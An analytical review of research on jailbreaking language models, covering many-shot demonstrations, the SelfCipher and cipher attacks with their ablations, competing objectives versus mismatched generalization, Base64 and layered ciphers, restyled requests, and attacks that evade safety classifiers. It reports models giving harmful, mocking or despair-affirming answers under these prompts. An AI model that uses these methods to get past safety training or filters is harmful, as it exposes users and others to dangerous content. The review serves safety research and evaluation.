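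On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 68% with one demonstration to 84% with 32. For the two Qwen models, the share started lower and rose more steeply. Pernisi and colleagues suggest that Qwen's multilingual design protected it. Gemma 2B's share fell at 32 demonstrations, but only because the model began to produce nonsense, which the judge counted as safe.

The starting rate of 68% is too high to credit to a single demonstration. Pernisi and colleagues report no separate rate for plain questions, and they do not make clear whether the "one-shot" prompt contained anything besides the real question. Some of these models may have refused little in Italian anyway. The 16-point rise is better evidence for the effect of demonstrations than either rate alone.

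Pernisi and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood with up to 64 demonstrations and found clear diminishing returns. This is compatible with the findings on Claude 2.0, because a power law also has diminishing returns. In the invented example, going from 1 to 4 demonstrations lowers the negative log-likelihood by 4, while going from 64 to 256 lowers it by only 0.5. It is hard to judge from 64 demonstrations whether such a curve has stopped falling, particularly with confidence intervals as wide as those in the Italian study.

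### A character that nobody named

In the earlier bread example, the three rhyming answers would suggest a poet even if no system prompt mentioned one. Harmful demonstrations could work the same way, by suggesting a speaker who doesn't refuse.

Two of the tests by Anil and colleagues come close to measuring the effect of demonstrations alone. In the first, the demonstrations were yes-or-no questions from a personality test, answered as a psychopath would answer them. No part of the prompt described a psychopath. After about 128 demonstrations, all five models tested (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. Claude 2.0 showed a similar trend on questions about narcissism and Machiavellianism. In the second test, the demonstrations showed an assistant insulting people who had asked ordinary questions, and Claude 2.0 became more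 likely to insult the next person as demonstrations were added.

Both results fit the idea that demonstrations bring out a character. But the final question came from the same set as the demonstrations, so the model could also have learned a rule for that kind of question without taking on a personality. A generally malicious character should also affect answers to other kinds of questions, and the evidence for this is mixed. Demonstrations of discrimination alone did not make Claude 2.0 help with deception, but varied demonstrations did.

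Research on fine-tuning has found that training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave harmfully in unrelated areas, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after such training to find the source of the effect. They used sparse autoencoders, which break hidden states down into many separate features. The training had strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity.

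Vetter and colleagues then steered individual features. Strengthening one could make a model without the bad training give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering could also return a misaligned model almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. So the features appear to represent characters from the model's pre-training data, and narrow examples of bad behaviour can activate them without naming any character.

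The steering results make this stronger evidence than a comparison of outputs, since they show that the features influence behaviour. But fine-tuning changes the model's weights and demonstrations in a prompt do not, so the experiment supports the character explanation of few-shot and many-shot jailbreaks only by analogy.

### A handful against hundreds

The number of demonstrations needed to weaken refusals varied widely between models. In tests by Wei and colleagues, five demonstrations had almost no effect on GPT-4, but ten made it comply almost half the time. In another study, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to at most 6% of the questions in any category after 16 demonstrations, and it took at least 128 to pass 50% in any category. The two studies used different requests and judges, so these figures don't establish that Claude 2.0 was more resistant. In both studies, though, a handful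 of demonstrations had little effect on a leading 2023 model, while a longer list had a large effect.

An attacker can also shorten the list of demonstrations by adding another jailbreak to the prompt. Anil and colleagues added a known one that makes the assistant's answer begin with a phrase of agreement. On questions about illegal or regulated goods, the combination produced more harmful answers than the demonstrations alone at every list length they tested. They suggest that another jailbreak can lower the formula's intercept, which exponentially reduces the number of demonstrations needed.

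## What happened when a role and a few demonstrations were combined?

SelfCipher combines a role with only three demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues developed it while studying whether safety training still works when the conversation is in cipher. They released the study in 2023 and presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### A cipher prompt, and the same prompt without a cipher

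The general method, CipherChat, places a system prompt before the user's request. The prompt casts the model as an expert in a particular cipher, tells it to converse in that cipher, and explains how the cipher works. It also includes a few demonstrations, which are harmful questions with harmful answers, all in cipher. These give the model both practice with the cipher and examples of complying with harmful requests. A program enciphers the real request before the model receives it and deciphers the reply. In early trials without the system prompt, the models tended to translate the enciphered text instead of answering it, so Yuan and colleagues added an instruction not to translate.

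SelfCipher keeps this outline but has no cipher. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert in an unspecified code, and a second instruction to understand and use the code replaces the explanation of its rules, since there are none. The demonstrations, the request and the reply are all in ordinary language. For the harmless question "How do I keep bread fresh?", the Caesar version of the prompt would contain "krz gr l nhhs euhdg iuhvk", while the SelfCipher version would contain the question as written. Yuan and colleagues hoped that the prompt would evoke a cipher inside the model.

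Unlike the rule-free DAN and the aggressive propagandist described earlier, an expert in codes has no obvious reason to help with a crime. The role also includes an instruction to answer in the code and a false claim that a code is in use. "Role" in this experiment therefore means the whole set of instructions, not only the character.

### The questions and the judge

Yuan and colleagues took their questions from a Chinese safety benchmark. They removed questions specific to China, sampled 199 from each of 11 domains, translated them into English with Google Translate, and corrected the translations by hand. They tested the June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 and GPT-4-0613, in both languages at temperature zero.

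Each prompt contained three demonstrations, the same three for every request in a domain. Yuan and colleagues drew the questions at random from the unused part of that domain, and human annotators wrote the harmful answers. The demonstrations therefore always matched the request's general subject, and each domain's result depends on a single set of three examples.

In human checks of 50 answers per setting in the Crimes domain, the GPT-4 judge was 96.3% accurate on average. Its accuracy was 97.9% on GPT-4's English answers to SelfCipher but only 79.2% on GPT-3.5's answers in ASCII. Yuan and colleagues did not report a check for the other ten domains, some of which used different judging prompts.

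Many of the questions outside Crimes are harmless. One asks whether using a phone for a long time affects eyesight. GPT-4 normally gave advice about eye strain, but under SelfCipher it mocked the user. When another person said that life felt meaningless, GPT-4 normally suggested talking to a professional, but under SelfCipher it agreed with the person's despair. These answers are unsafe, but the change is mainly in the model's attitude, as it was with the propagandist persona.

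Under the cipher prompts, nearly 100% of responses were unsafe in the domains of unfairness, insults and mental health, but many questions in these domains express opinions or feelings. The rates were lower for privacy, "unsafe topics", and questions that ask how to avoid something harmful. Crimes is a better domain for studying refusals, though some of its questions are mild too. For example, GPT-4 could answer one about trading counterfeit money online by explaining that it is illegal.

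### Results on questions about crime

The first table gives the English results for the Crimes domain. Human readers judged validity on 50 responses per setting, while the unsafety rate covers all 199 questions. Atbash reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z, and the ASCII version replaces each character with its numeric code. A dash means the model produced hardly any valid answers.

| English prompt | GPT-3.5 valid | GPT-3.5 unsafe | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 unsafe |
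|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Three demonstrations only | 100% | 3.5% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Atbash | 0% | – | 24% | – |
| Morse code | 0% | – | 86% | 55.3% |
| Caesar cipher | 0% | – | 94% | 73.4% |
| ASCII | 48% | 37.2% | 100% | 68.3% |
| SelfCipher | 100% | 38.2% | 96% | 70.9% |

For Chinese, Yuan and colleagues used four character encodings, the standards by which computers represent text as numbers.

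| Chinese prompt | GPT-3.5 valid | GPT-3.5 unsafe | GPT-4 valid | GPT-4 unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Three demonstrations only | 100% | 5.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GBK | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| ASCII | 6% | – | 6% | – |
| UTF | 52% | 39.2% | 98% | 46.2% |
| Unicode | 72% | 26.6% | 98% | 10.7% |
| SelfCipher | 100% | 35.7% | 100% | 53.3% |

Three demonstrations alone had as little effect on GPT-4 in English as five did in the tests by Wei and colleagues. But adding instructions about a nonexistent code raised the rate to 70.9%.

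In the Crimes domain, SelfCipher came first in only two of the four combinations of model and language, although the paper's abstract says it beat real ciphers "in almost all cases". The Caesar cipher did slightly better on GPT-4 in English, with about 146 unsafe answers out of 199 against 141 for SelfCipher, and UTF did slightly better on GPT-3.5 in Chinese. A difference of five answers is too small to rank Caesar and SelfCipher in English, so the safer conclusion is that SelfCipher, which has nothing to decode, did about as well as the best real cipher.

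SelfCipher also has the advantage that the models can always read it, which has little to do with safety training. On GPT-3.5, ASCII and SelfCipher had almost the same unsafety rate in English (37.2% and 38.2%), but only about half of the ASCII responses were valid. If all the unsafe responses were valid, about 78% of the valid ASCII responses were unsafe, roughly twice the share for SelfCipher. This estimate is rough because it combines a sample of 50 with the full set and because the judge was least accurate in this setting. It suggests that when GPT-3.5 could use ASCII, the encoding weakened its safety training more than SelfCipher did.

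GPT-4 was usually less safe than GPT-3.5 under these prompts. Averaged over all 11 domains, ASCII succeeded 72.1% of the time on GPT-4 and 23.7% on GPT-3.5 in English. For Unicode in Chinese, the averages were 45.2% and 17.4%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's better ability to understand and follow instructions. With a real cipher, much of the gap could come from GPT-3.5's failure to read or write it. That can't explain the gap under SelfCipher, where GPT-3.5's answers were all valid, but a greater tendency in GPT-4 to follow the instructions could.

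Yuan and colleagues also tried ciphers they invented themselves, which randomly mapped letters in English and randomly substituted characters in Chinese. These failed even with more than ten demonstrations. The successful ciphers are all well known, and Yuan and colleagues infer that the models rely on what they learned about those ciphers in pre-training.

### Removing one part at a time

Yuan and colleagues then removed the role instructions and the demonstrations separately. For GPT-4 in English, the four combinations gave these unsafety rates:

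| | No demonstrations | Three harmful demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| No role instructions | 0% | 1.0% |
| Role instructions | 3.0% | 70.9% |

Out of 199 questions, the demonstrations alone produced about two unsafe answers, the role alone about six, and the two together 141. If the effects in percentage points added up, the combination would have produced unsafe answers to 4% of the questions, rather than 71%. Percentage points may be the wrong scale for adding the effects, but the combined prompt was far more effective than either part alone.

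The demonstrations also had to be harmful. When Yuan and colleagues kept the role instructions and replaced the three demonstrations with harmless questions and answers, the rate was 1.0%. The model therefore needed more than examples of how a conversation in the supposed code should look.

The same comparison for both models and languages follows. The rate for plain requests was 0% in every case.

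| Model and language | Demonstrations only | Role only | Role and harmful demonstrations | Role and harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 1.0% | 3.0% | 70.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4, Chinese | 0.5% | 4.5% | 53.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5, English | 3.5% | 12.6% | 38.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5, Chinese | 5.5% | 6.5% | 35.7% | 2.0% |

In all four rows, the combination produced more unsafe answers than the two parts added together. The contrast is weaker for GPT-3.5, especially in English, where the role instructions alone already had some effect. GPT-3.5 was more affected than GPT-4 by each part alone but less affected by the combination. In every row, harmless demonstrations gave a lower rate of unsafe answers than no demonstrations. They may have led the model to answer as an assistant normally does, much as the demonstrations of refusal did in the defence that Wei and colleagues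 tested.

The real ciphers depended on the two parts differently. These are the results for GPT-4 in English:

| Prompt | Complete | Without role instructions | Without demonstrations | With harmless demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 55.3% | 60.8% | – | 39.7% |
| Caesar cipher | 73.4% | 52.8% | – | 25.6% |
| ASCII | 68.3% | 57.8% | 6.5% | 2.0% |
| SelfCipher | 70.9% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

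Without the role instructions, the three real ciphers (ASCII, Morse and Caesar) still produced unsafe answers more than half the time, and the rate for Morse rose slightly. SelfCipher almost completely stopped working, because without those instructions it is an ordinary few-shot prompt. When the demonstrations were harmless, Morse and Caesar still produced unsafe answers at a substantial rate, but ASCII and SelfCipher did not.

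The difference between real ciphers and SelfCipher was less consistent elsewhere. In Chinese, removing the role instructions cut UTF's rate from 46.2% to 2.5% on GPT-4, but only from 39.2% to 36.7% on GPT-3.5. Replacing the harmful demonstrations with harmless ones raised the GPT-3.5 rate to 43.7%. Neither the instructions nor the harmful content of the demonstrations seems to have mattered much for that model and encoding.

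This ablation (an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes) removed the role instructions as a block, so it doesn't separate the effect of the expert character from that of the instruction to use a code. Yuan and colleagues also did not report how the results change with other sets of demonstrations or with more than three. A different three might have had a larger or smaller effect, but all 199 questions used the same ones, so the results don't show how much the choice matters.

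### Replacing the code with a real language

A further test narrows down which part of the role instructions mattered. Yuan and colleagues kept the prompt and its harmful demonstrations but replaced the name of the code with "English", so the prompt told the model that it was an expert in English and should converse in English. GPT-4's unsafety rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0%, the same as with demonstrations alone. With the corresponding change in Chinese, the rate fell from 53.3% to 9.6%.

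The altered prompt still cast the model as an expert and gave it emphatic instructions about how to converse, so the English result suggests that these were not enough. The claim that the conversation was in something other than ordinary English seems to have been necessary. In Chinese, a smaller effect remained. The 9.6% rate is about 19 unsafe answers, compared with one for demonstrations alone, so the rest of the instructions may have contributed there.

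The jailbreak also worked without the word "cipher". In preliminary trials, Yuan and colleagues replaced it with a nonsense word and with a term for an invented language, and GPT-4 still gave a harmful answer. When they replaced it with a term for human language in general, GPT-4 refused. The appendix reporting these trials shows only one question, so it is unclear how often other terms work.

Yuan and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is the secret cipher, and the other is that telling the model to stop using natural language takes it outside the conditions of its safety training. The substitution test doesn't distinguish between them, because replacing the code with English removes both the mention of a cipher and that instruction.

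A test on harmless tasks shows that the prompt did not make the models less capable. On 100 general instructions, human readers counted 99 of GPT-4's answers under SelfCipher as successful, compared with 98 in ASCII and 84 in the Caesar cipher. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 98 under SelfCipher but only 37 in ASCII. GPT-4's one failure under SelfCipher came when it was asked to label the sentence "That test was a breeze" as positive, negative or neutral. It instead interpreted the sentence as a coded message that a mission had gone well. So GPT-4 sometimes acted on the claim that a code was in use, although it usually answered in plain English.

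### A wide spread between models

Yuan and colleagues also tried SelfCipher on six other models, using samples of 50 responses to English questions about crime. Both rates in this table are shares of all responses.

| Model | Valid | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Chat 180B | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80% | 16% |
| Claude 2 | 100% | 6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 100% | 2% |
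| Llama 2 70B | 100% | 0% |

All six models could answer a SelfCipher prompt, but none could communicate usefully in the Caesar cipher. Only Claude 2 could do so in ASCII, and it gave no unsafe answers there. SelfCipher therefore works on models too weak for a real cipher, but a model that can read the prompt isn't necessarily vulnerable to it. For example, text-davinci-003 (an OpenAI model from 2022) and Llama 2 70B gave valid answers every time but almost never unsafe ones.

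The table doesn't support a general rule about model size. Falcon, the largest open model, was the most vulnerable, but the largest Llama 2 was the least vulnerable. Yuan and colleagues ran Llama 2 70B through a public demonstration page hosted by Hugging Face. They suspect that the page added a safety prompt, in which case the 70B model's 0% isn't comparable with the results for the smaller versions.

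The small samples also make these percentages imprecise. The 24% for Llama 2 13B is 12 answers out of 50, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 37%, which includes the 16% for the 7B version. Yuan and colleagues also did not report how these models answered the same questions without the prompt. Falcon might have given unsafe answers to many of them anyway, so its 70% is weaker evidence for the technique than GPT-4's 70.9%, which was up from zero without the prompt.

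Claude 2's result is surprising because the personas that Shah and colleagues tested worked better on it than on GPT-4, while the role and demonstrations here worked better on GPT-4. The requests were very different, but a model that responds strongly to a tailored character evidently does not necessarily respond strongly to a code expert with three demonstrations.

### Later tests

Few researchers have tested SelfCipher separately since then. The closest thing to an independent replication is in an appendix to *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024), a paper about a defence that filters prompts. Liu, Wang and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to GPT-4 without the defence, using SelfCipher and three of the real ciphers.

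| Prompt | Unsafe, Yuan and colleagues | Attack success, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCipher | 70.9% | 52% |
| Caesar cipher | 73.4% | 56% |
| Morse code | 55.3% | 30% |
| ASCII | 68.3% | 0% |

SelfCipher again worked about half the time or better, and the Caesar cipher again did slightly better, this time by two requests out of 50. The two columns use different questions and ways of counting, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become more resistant. ASCII's complete failure is harder to reconcile with the original result. Liu and colleagues describe SelfCipher as similar to a few-shot jailbreak, but did not test the demonstrations without the role.

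Yuan and several of the same coauthors also conducted the second direct test, so it isn't independent. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes SelfCipher as a combination of role-playing and a few-shot attack. The researchers used five fixed harmful demonstrations and 200 harmful questions from two benchmarks, and scored the answers by hand. They counted an answer as harmful only if it gave specific information that someone could use, which is stricter than asking a judge whether an answer is toxic.

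SelfCipher succeeded on 81.0% of the questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo-0125, released in early 2024, but on only 6.5% with GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024. In the original study, GPT-4 had been more vulnerable than GPT-3.5. The strict scoring can't explain the low rate on GPT-4 Turbo, because another attack, which hides the request in a programming task, succeeded on 82.5% of the same questions with that model. OpenAI may have trained the newer model against prompts of this kind, or improvements in its general safety training may have happened to cover them.

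Post-training made a difference for Llama 3 70B. Meta's official chat version gave no harmful answers to SelfCipher. A version that the researchers trained from the same base model, using ordinary instructions and standard safety examples, gave harmful answers 51.5% of the time. A similar version of Mistral's 8×7B model did so 90.5% of the time. In 2024, five demonstrations and a role could still defeat basic safety training, but not the more thorough training behind the official Llama model.

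Other comparisons are less informative because they report a single score for cipher attacks, which doesn't show how much SelfCipher contributed. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a common software framework for jailbreaks. Its cipher method, which includes ASCII, Caesar, Morse and a self-defined cipher, scored 75% on GPT-4-0613, the highest of the 11 attacks tested on that model, and 80% on GPT-3.5. Demonstrations alone scored 1% on GPT-4-0613 and 0% on GPT-3.5, which fits the original finding.

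*CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used CipherChat as a baseline for its own attack. On 820 harmful requests, CipherChat scored 57.6% on GPT-4 and 37.2% on GPT-3.5 (both November 2023 versions). This paper, too, reports one figure per model for the whole method.

Scores for the combination also differ between studies. On Llama 2 13B, the cipher method scored 90% in the tests by Zhou and colleagues but 23.3% in those by Lv and colleagues, although both used a GPT-4 model as the judge and 520 of the 820 requests in the second study came from AdvBench, the set used in the first. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks*, a 2024 comparison of thirteen models, found every strategy highly effective except cipher attacks and demonstrations used alone. Differences this large suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which cipher researchers use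 and how they implement the prompt.

None of these later studies removed SelfCipher's role and demonstrations one at a time or repeated the test with "English" in place of the code. The evidence that the two parts work much better together still comes from one family of prompts and two OpenAI models from June 2023.

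## How does this differ from encoding the request?

SelfCipher and the Caesar cipher were about equally effective on GPT-4, but they may work for different reasons. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed that safety training fails in two distinct ways, and most later work has adopted their terms. (This is Alexander Wei, not the Wei who led the work on the In-Context Attack.)

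### Two ways for safety training to fail

A prompt can make a chat model's training to predict text and follow instructions conflict with its safety training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt call this competing objectives. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A user asks the model to play a village gossip who can't keep a secret, and to write a summary that opens with "The murderer turns out to be". Staying in role and following the instruction both favour giving the name, and a refusal would be a strange way to continue after that opening.

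The other failure is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have skills that its safety training didn't cover. In the same example, the user could ask "zkr glg lw", which is "who did it" in the Caesar cipher. If the model learned that cipher from the web, but every spoiler request in its safety training was in plain language, it may answer. In that case, the request doesn't trigger a refusal, so no other goal has to outweigh one.

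Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt trace competing objectives to the quantity that developers maximise in training. They point to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In simplified form, its objective is

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ·E[log π(text)]

Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model before this stage. KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, and the last term rewards the model for still predicting pre-training text well. The constants β and γ set the weights of these two terms.

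Without the last term, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x)·e^(r/β). In an invented example, the reward multiplies the odds of refusing rather than complying by 150. If the earlier model refused a plain request 30% of the time, the trained model refuses it 98.5% of the time. If a forced cheerful opening cuts the earlier model's refusals to 0.1%, the trained model refuses 13% of the time with the same reward. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, so the example shows only the direction of the effect.

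### Role-play and Base64 on three models

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tested 30 kinds of prompt on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests, drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. They did not grade the quality of the answers.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* tested competing objectives by changing one detail of a prompt at a time. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when told to begin with an agreeable phrase, but only 6% when told to begin with "Hello!" Rules against the usual wording of a refusal succeeded 25% of the time, and reversing those rules never succeeded. On Claude v1.3, the agreeable phrase had no effect, but the rules still succeeded 16% of the time.

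For mismatched generalization, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used Base64, a standard way to write data as text. With both the request and the answer in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the requests and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. With only the request encoded, the rates were 9% and 0%, and with only the answer encoded they were 6% and 3%. These results show the advantage of encoding both much more clearly than they support the researchers' conclusion that encoding the request matters more than encoding the answer. On GPT-4 that difference is a single request out of 32, and on Claude it goes the other way.

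An attack based on role-play and one based on encoding also responded differently to a change of model:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| A widely shared role-play prompt | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 request and answer | 3% | 34% | 38% |

GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable to role-play but almost immune to Base64, because it couldn't read the encoding. About 91% of its responses to Base64 prompts were unclear. GPT-4 could read Base64, which also made it vulnerable to requests encoded that way.

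Claude v1.3 shows that a developer can fix the role-play failure without fixing the encoding one. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. They write that every role-play attack on it failed, although one succeeded 9% of the time in their own results. The model also refused a harmless request when it came with these role-play prompts, so the training had made it refuse the role-play itself.

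These results describe the models' behaviour; Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt could not inspect the models or their training data, and they call their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two-failure explanation a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers do not understand well enough why safeguards fail.

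### Where SelfCipher fits

Encoding attacks are the standard example of mismatched generalization. Persona prompts mostly rely on competing objectives, since a role is an instruction and often comes with others about how to answer. DAN, for example, combines a dense list of rules with a fixed opening for each reply. Demonstrations contain no instruction, but they make compliance the likely continuation, so the model's training to predict text conflicts with its training to refuse. A prompt with hundreds of demonstrations may also be unlike anything in the safety training, which would make it a case of mismatched generalization as well.

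SelfCipher is harder to classify. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) groups it with encryption-based attacks, as a scheme derived from classical ciphers, although SelfCipher encrypts nothing. Its role instructions and harmful demonstrations look like an example of competing objectives. But the test with "English" in place of the code suggested that the attack also depended on claiming that the text was in an unusual form.

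Mismatched generalization can occur with readable text. One of the attacks in *Jailbroken* surrounded the harmful request with unrelated ones, all in plain English, and succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude v1.3. Safety training might similarly cover every word of a SelfCipher prompt but not the situation it describes, in which the model has supposedly stopped using natural language. Yuan and colleagues suggest two explanations, one of which is close to this.

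Comparing models doesn't settle whether SelfCipher works more like an encoding or like role-play. SelfCipher worked better on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and so did Base64, but the role-play prompt did not. On the other hand, SelfCipher rarely worked on Claude 2, and role-play rarely worked on Claude v1.3. The studies used different requests and model versions, so neither similarity is strong evidence.

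*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) offers a broader version of the second failure. It hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together because safety training does not cover the combination. SelfCipher would fit that description, but one can say the same of any jailbreak once it has worked. The hypothesis only makes predictions if someone specifies beforehand which prompts the training covers.

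### Invented ciphers and better decoders

The 2023 models couldn't use the ciphers that Yuan and colleagues invented. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, found that later models could use invented ciphers, and that this created a new weakness. The researchers later extended the study to GPT-5.

In a first test, five models tried to decode 240 harmless sentences written in ten ciphers. They decoded about 36% of the sentences in well-known ciphers and 22% in rare or invented ones. Accuracy fell by 79% on average when random characters replaced the English text, so the models were partly guessing likely sentences instead of applying the cipher's rules.

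For the attacks, Handa and colleagues used 50 AdvBench requests and added a sentence that nudged the model towards an unsafe answer. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. They tested two methods: ACE, which uses one rare or invented cipher, and LACE, which applies one cipher on top of another. The table shows the highest success rate of each method.

| Model | Readable request | One cipher (ACE) | Layered ciphers (LACE) |
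|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 4% | 60% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 8% |

Handa and colleagues conclude that models that are better at decoding are more vulnerable to layered ciphers. Their best evidence comes from comparing 12 layered ciphers on a single model, GPT-4o. The attack succeeded on 60% to 78% of requests with the six ciphers that GPT-4o decoded at least half the time, and on 8% to 42% with the six that it decoded at most 26% of the time.

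GPT-5 doesn't fit the conclusion, because it decoded 72% to 82% of the layered requests but gave unsafe answers to at most four of the 50. It also answered harmless encoded questions correctly, so it wasn't rejecting all encoded text. A model has to make some sense of a cipher before the cipher can work as a jailbreak, but it can also understand an encoded request and still refuse it.

The rise from 60% to 72% on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, is also weaker evidence for layering than it looks. It is a difference between 30 and 36 successful requests, and it compares the best of five single ciphers with the best of 12 layered versions, which favours layering. A fairer comparison keeps the first cipher the same. That cipher succeeded 26% of the time alone and between 38% and 72% with a second layer, so layering probably did help. The judge may have inflated all these figures,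 since Handa and colleagues acknowledge that it often marked this model's answers unsafe because of harmful text in the model's reasoning.

On the AdvBench requests, GPT-4o decoded three well-known ciphers at least 92% of the time but gave unsafe answers to only 10% to 24% of the requests. Handa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can easily add known ciphers to safety training. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, attacks using the same three ciphers succeeded about half the time, so if GPT-4o had such training, it was far from complete.

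### When only the manner changes

A restyled request, which keeps its meaning but changes its tone, falls between a plain request and an encoded one. For example, "How do I keep bread fresh?" might become "I'm so worried the bread will go mouldy before the children get home. How can I keep it fresh?" *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) tested 11 such styles, including fearful, curious, polite and threatening. Panda and Rai restyled 512 harmful requests from three existing collections, using fixed templates or rewrites by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also judged the answers of 16 models.

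The largest increase was on Llama 3.2 3B, where the success rate on HarmBench requests rose from 7.0% to 64.5%. But the higher figure seems to count a request as a success if any of its 11 versions worked. Averaged over all 16 models, the original requests succeeded about 10% of the time and GPT-4.1's rewrites about 36%, yet no single style averaged more than 13.8%. Eleven independent tries with a 7% chance each would succeed at least once 55% of the time. The versions of a request aren't independent, but the extra attempts could still account for much of the increase.

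The differences between styles are more informative, because each style had the same number of attempts. On HarmBench, the fearful, curious and compassionate styles succeeded 12% to 14% of the time, while the angry, threatening and scolding ones stayed below 5%. Panda and Rai offer an explanation for each kind of failure. Models may have learned to respond helpfully to people who sound worried or kind, which would compete with refusing. Safety training may also consist mostly of harmful requests in neutral wording and cover other tones less well.

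As a defence, Panda and Rai had GPT-4.1 rewrite each prompt in a neutral style before the target model received it. On Llama 3.3 70B, this cut the success rate on HarmBench from 63.0% to 14.0%, which they treat as causal evidence that style matters. But on JailbreakHub, a set based on the prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, the neutral versions succeeded 14.6% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the original prompts before any restyling. The rewriting therefore probably removed personas and other jailbreak text as well as tone.

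### What a jailbreak costs in quality

A cipher can get past a refusal and still produce a poor answer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology, and compared each Claude model's accuracy with and without the jailbreak. A drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% is a relative loss of 25%.

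Averaged over all the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Representative attacks without a cipher, including role-play, reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model more capable than Haiku. Complex ciphers reduced accuracy more, and the loss shrank more slowly as models improved. In transcripts from three models, accuracy was strongly correlated with success at decoding (0.79).

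Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they could translate accurately. They also cite a study that found almost no loss in performance from many-shot jailbreaks, whose demonstrations are in plain language. GPT-4's results on harmless instructions suggest that SelfCipher also causes little loss.

Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they assume that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. Their results also don't cover personas that lead the model to sound compliant while withholding the substance, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

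### Are readable attacks harder to detect?

Panda and Rai say stylistic attacks are hard to detect because they resemble ordinary communication. That depends on the detector. Some filters look for strange text, for example by measuring how improbable it is under a language model. Such a filter would notice a block of Base64 but not a persona or a worried tone.

A filter that judges content can read a plain request directly, along with any harmful demonstrations and the answer, but it has to decode a cipher first. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argue that a filter built on a weaker model will miss whatever only the stronger model can read. They therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. Listing forbidden ciphers wouldn't be enough because, as *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* points out, there are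 far too many possible substitutions.

Zhu and colleagues tested 28 attacks on 25 harmful biology requests against a classifier that Anthropic uses to check both prompts and answers. The classifier blocked most of the attacks nearly every time. Some complex ciphers got past it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Two attacks that left the question unencoded evaded the classifier at least as often, with much less loss of accuracy. One succeeded 84% of the time on two of three models, and the other at least 92% of the time on all three. Unlike an ordinary persona, both targeted the classifier itself.

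Plain language hides an attack from filters that look for odd text, but filters that check meaning can catch it, though they may misjudge it. Ciphers can also get past filters that check meaning. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports cipher jailbreaks of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.5 that harmfulness classifiers did not stop.

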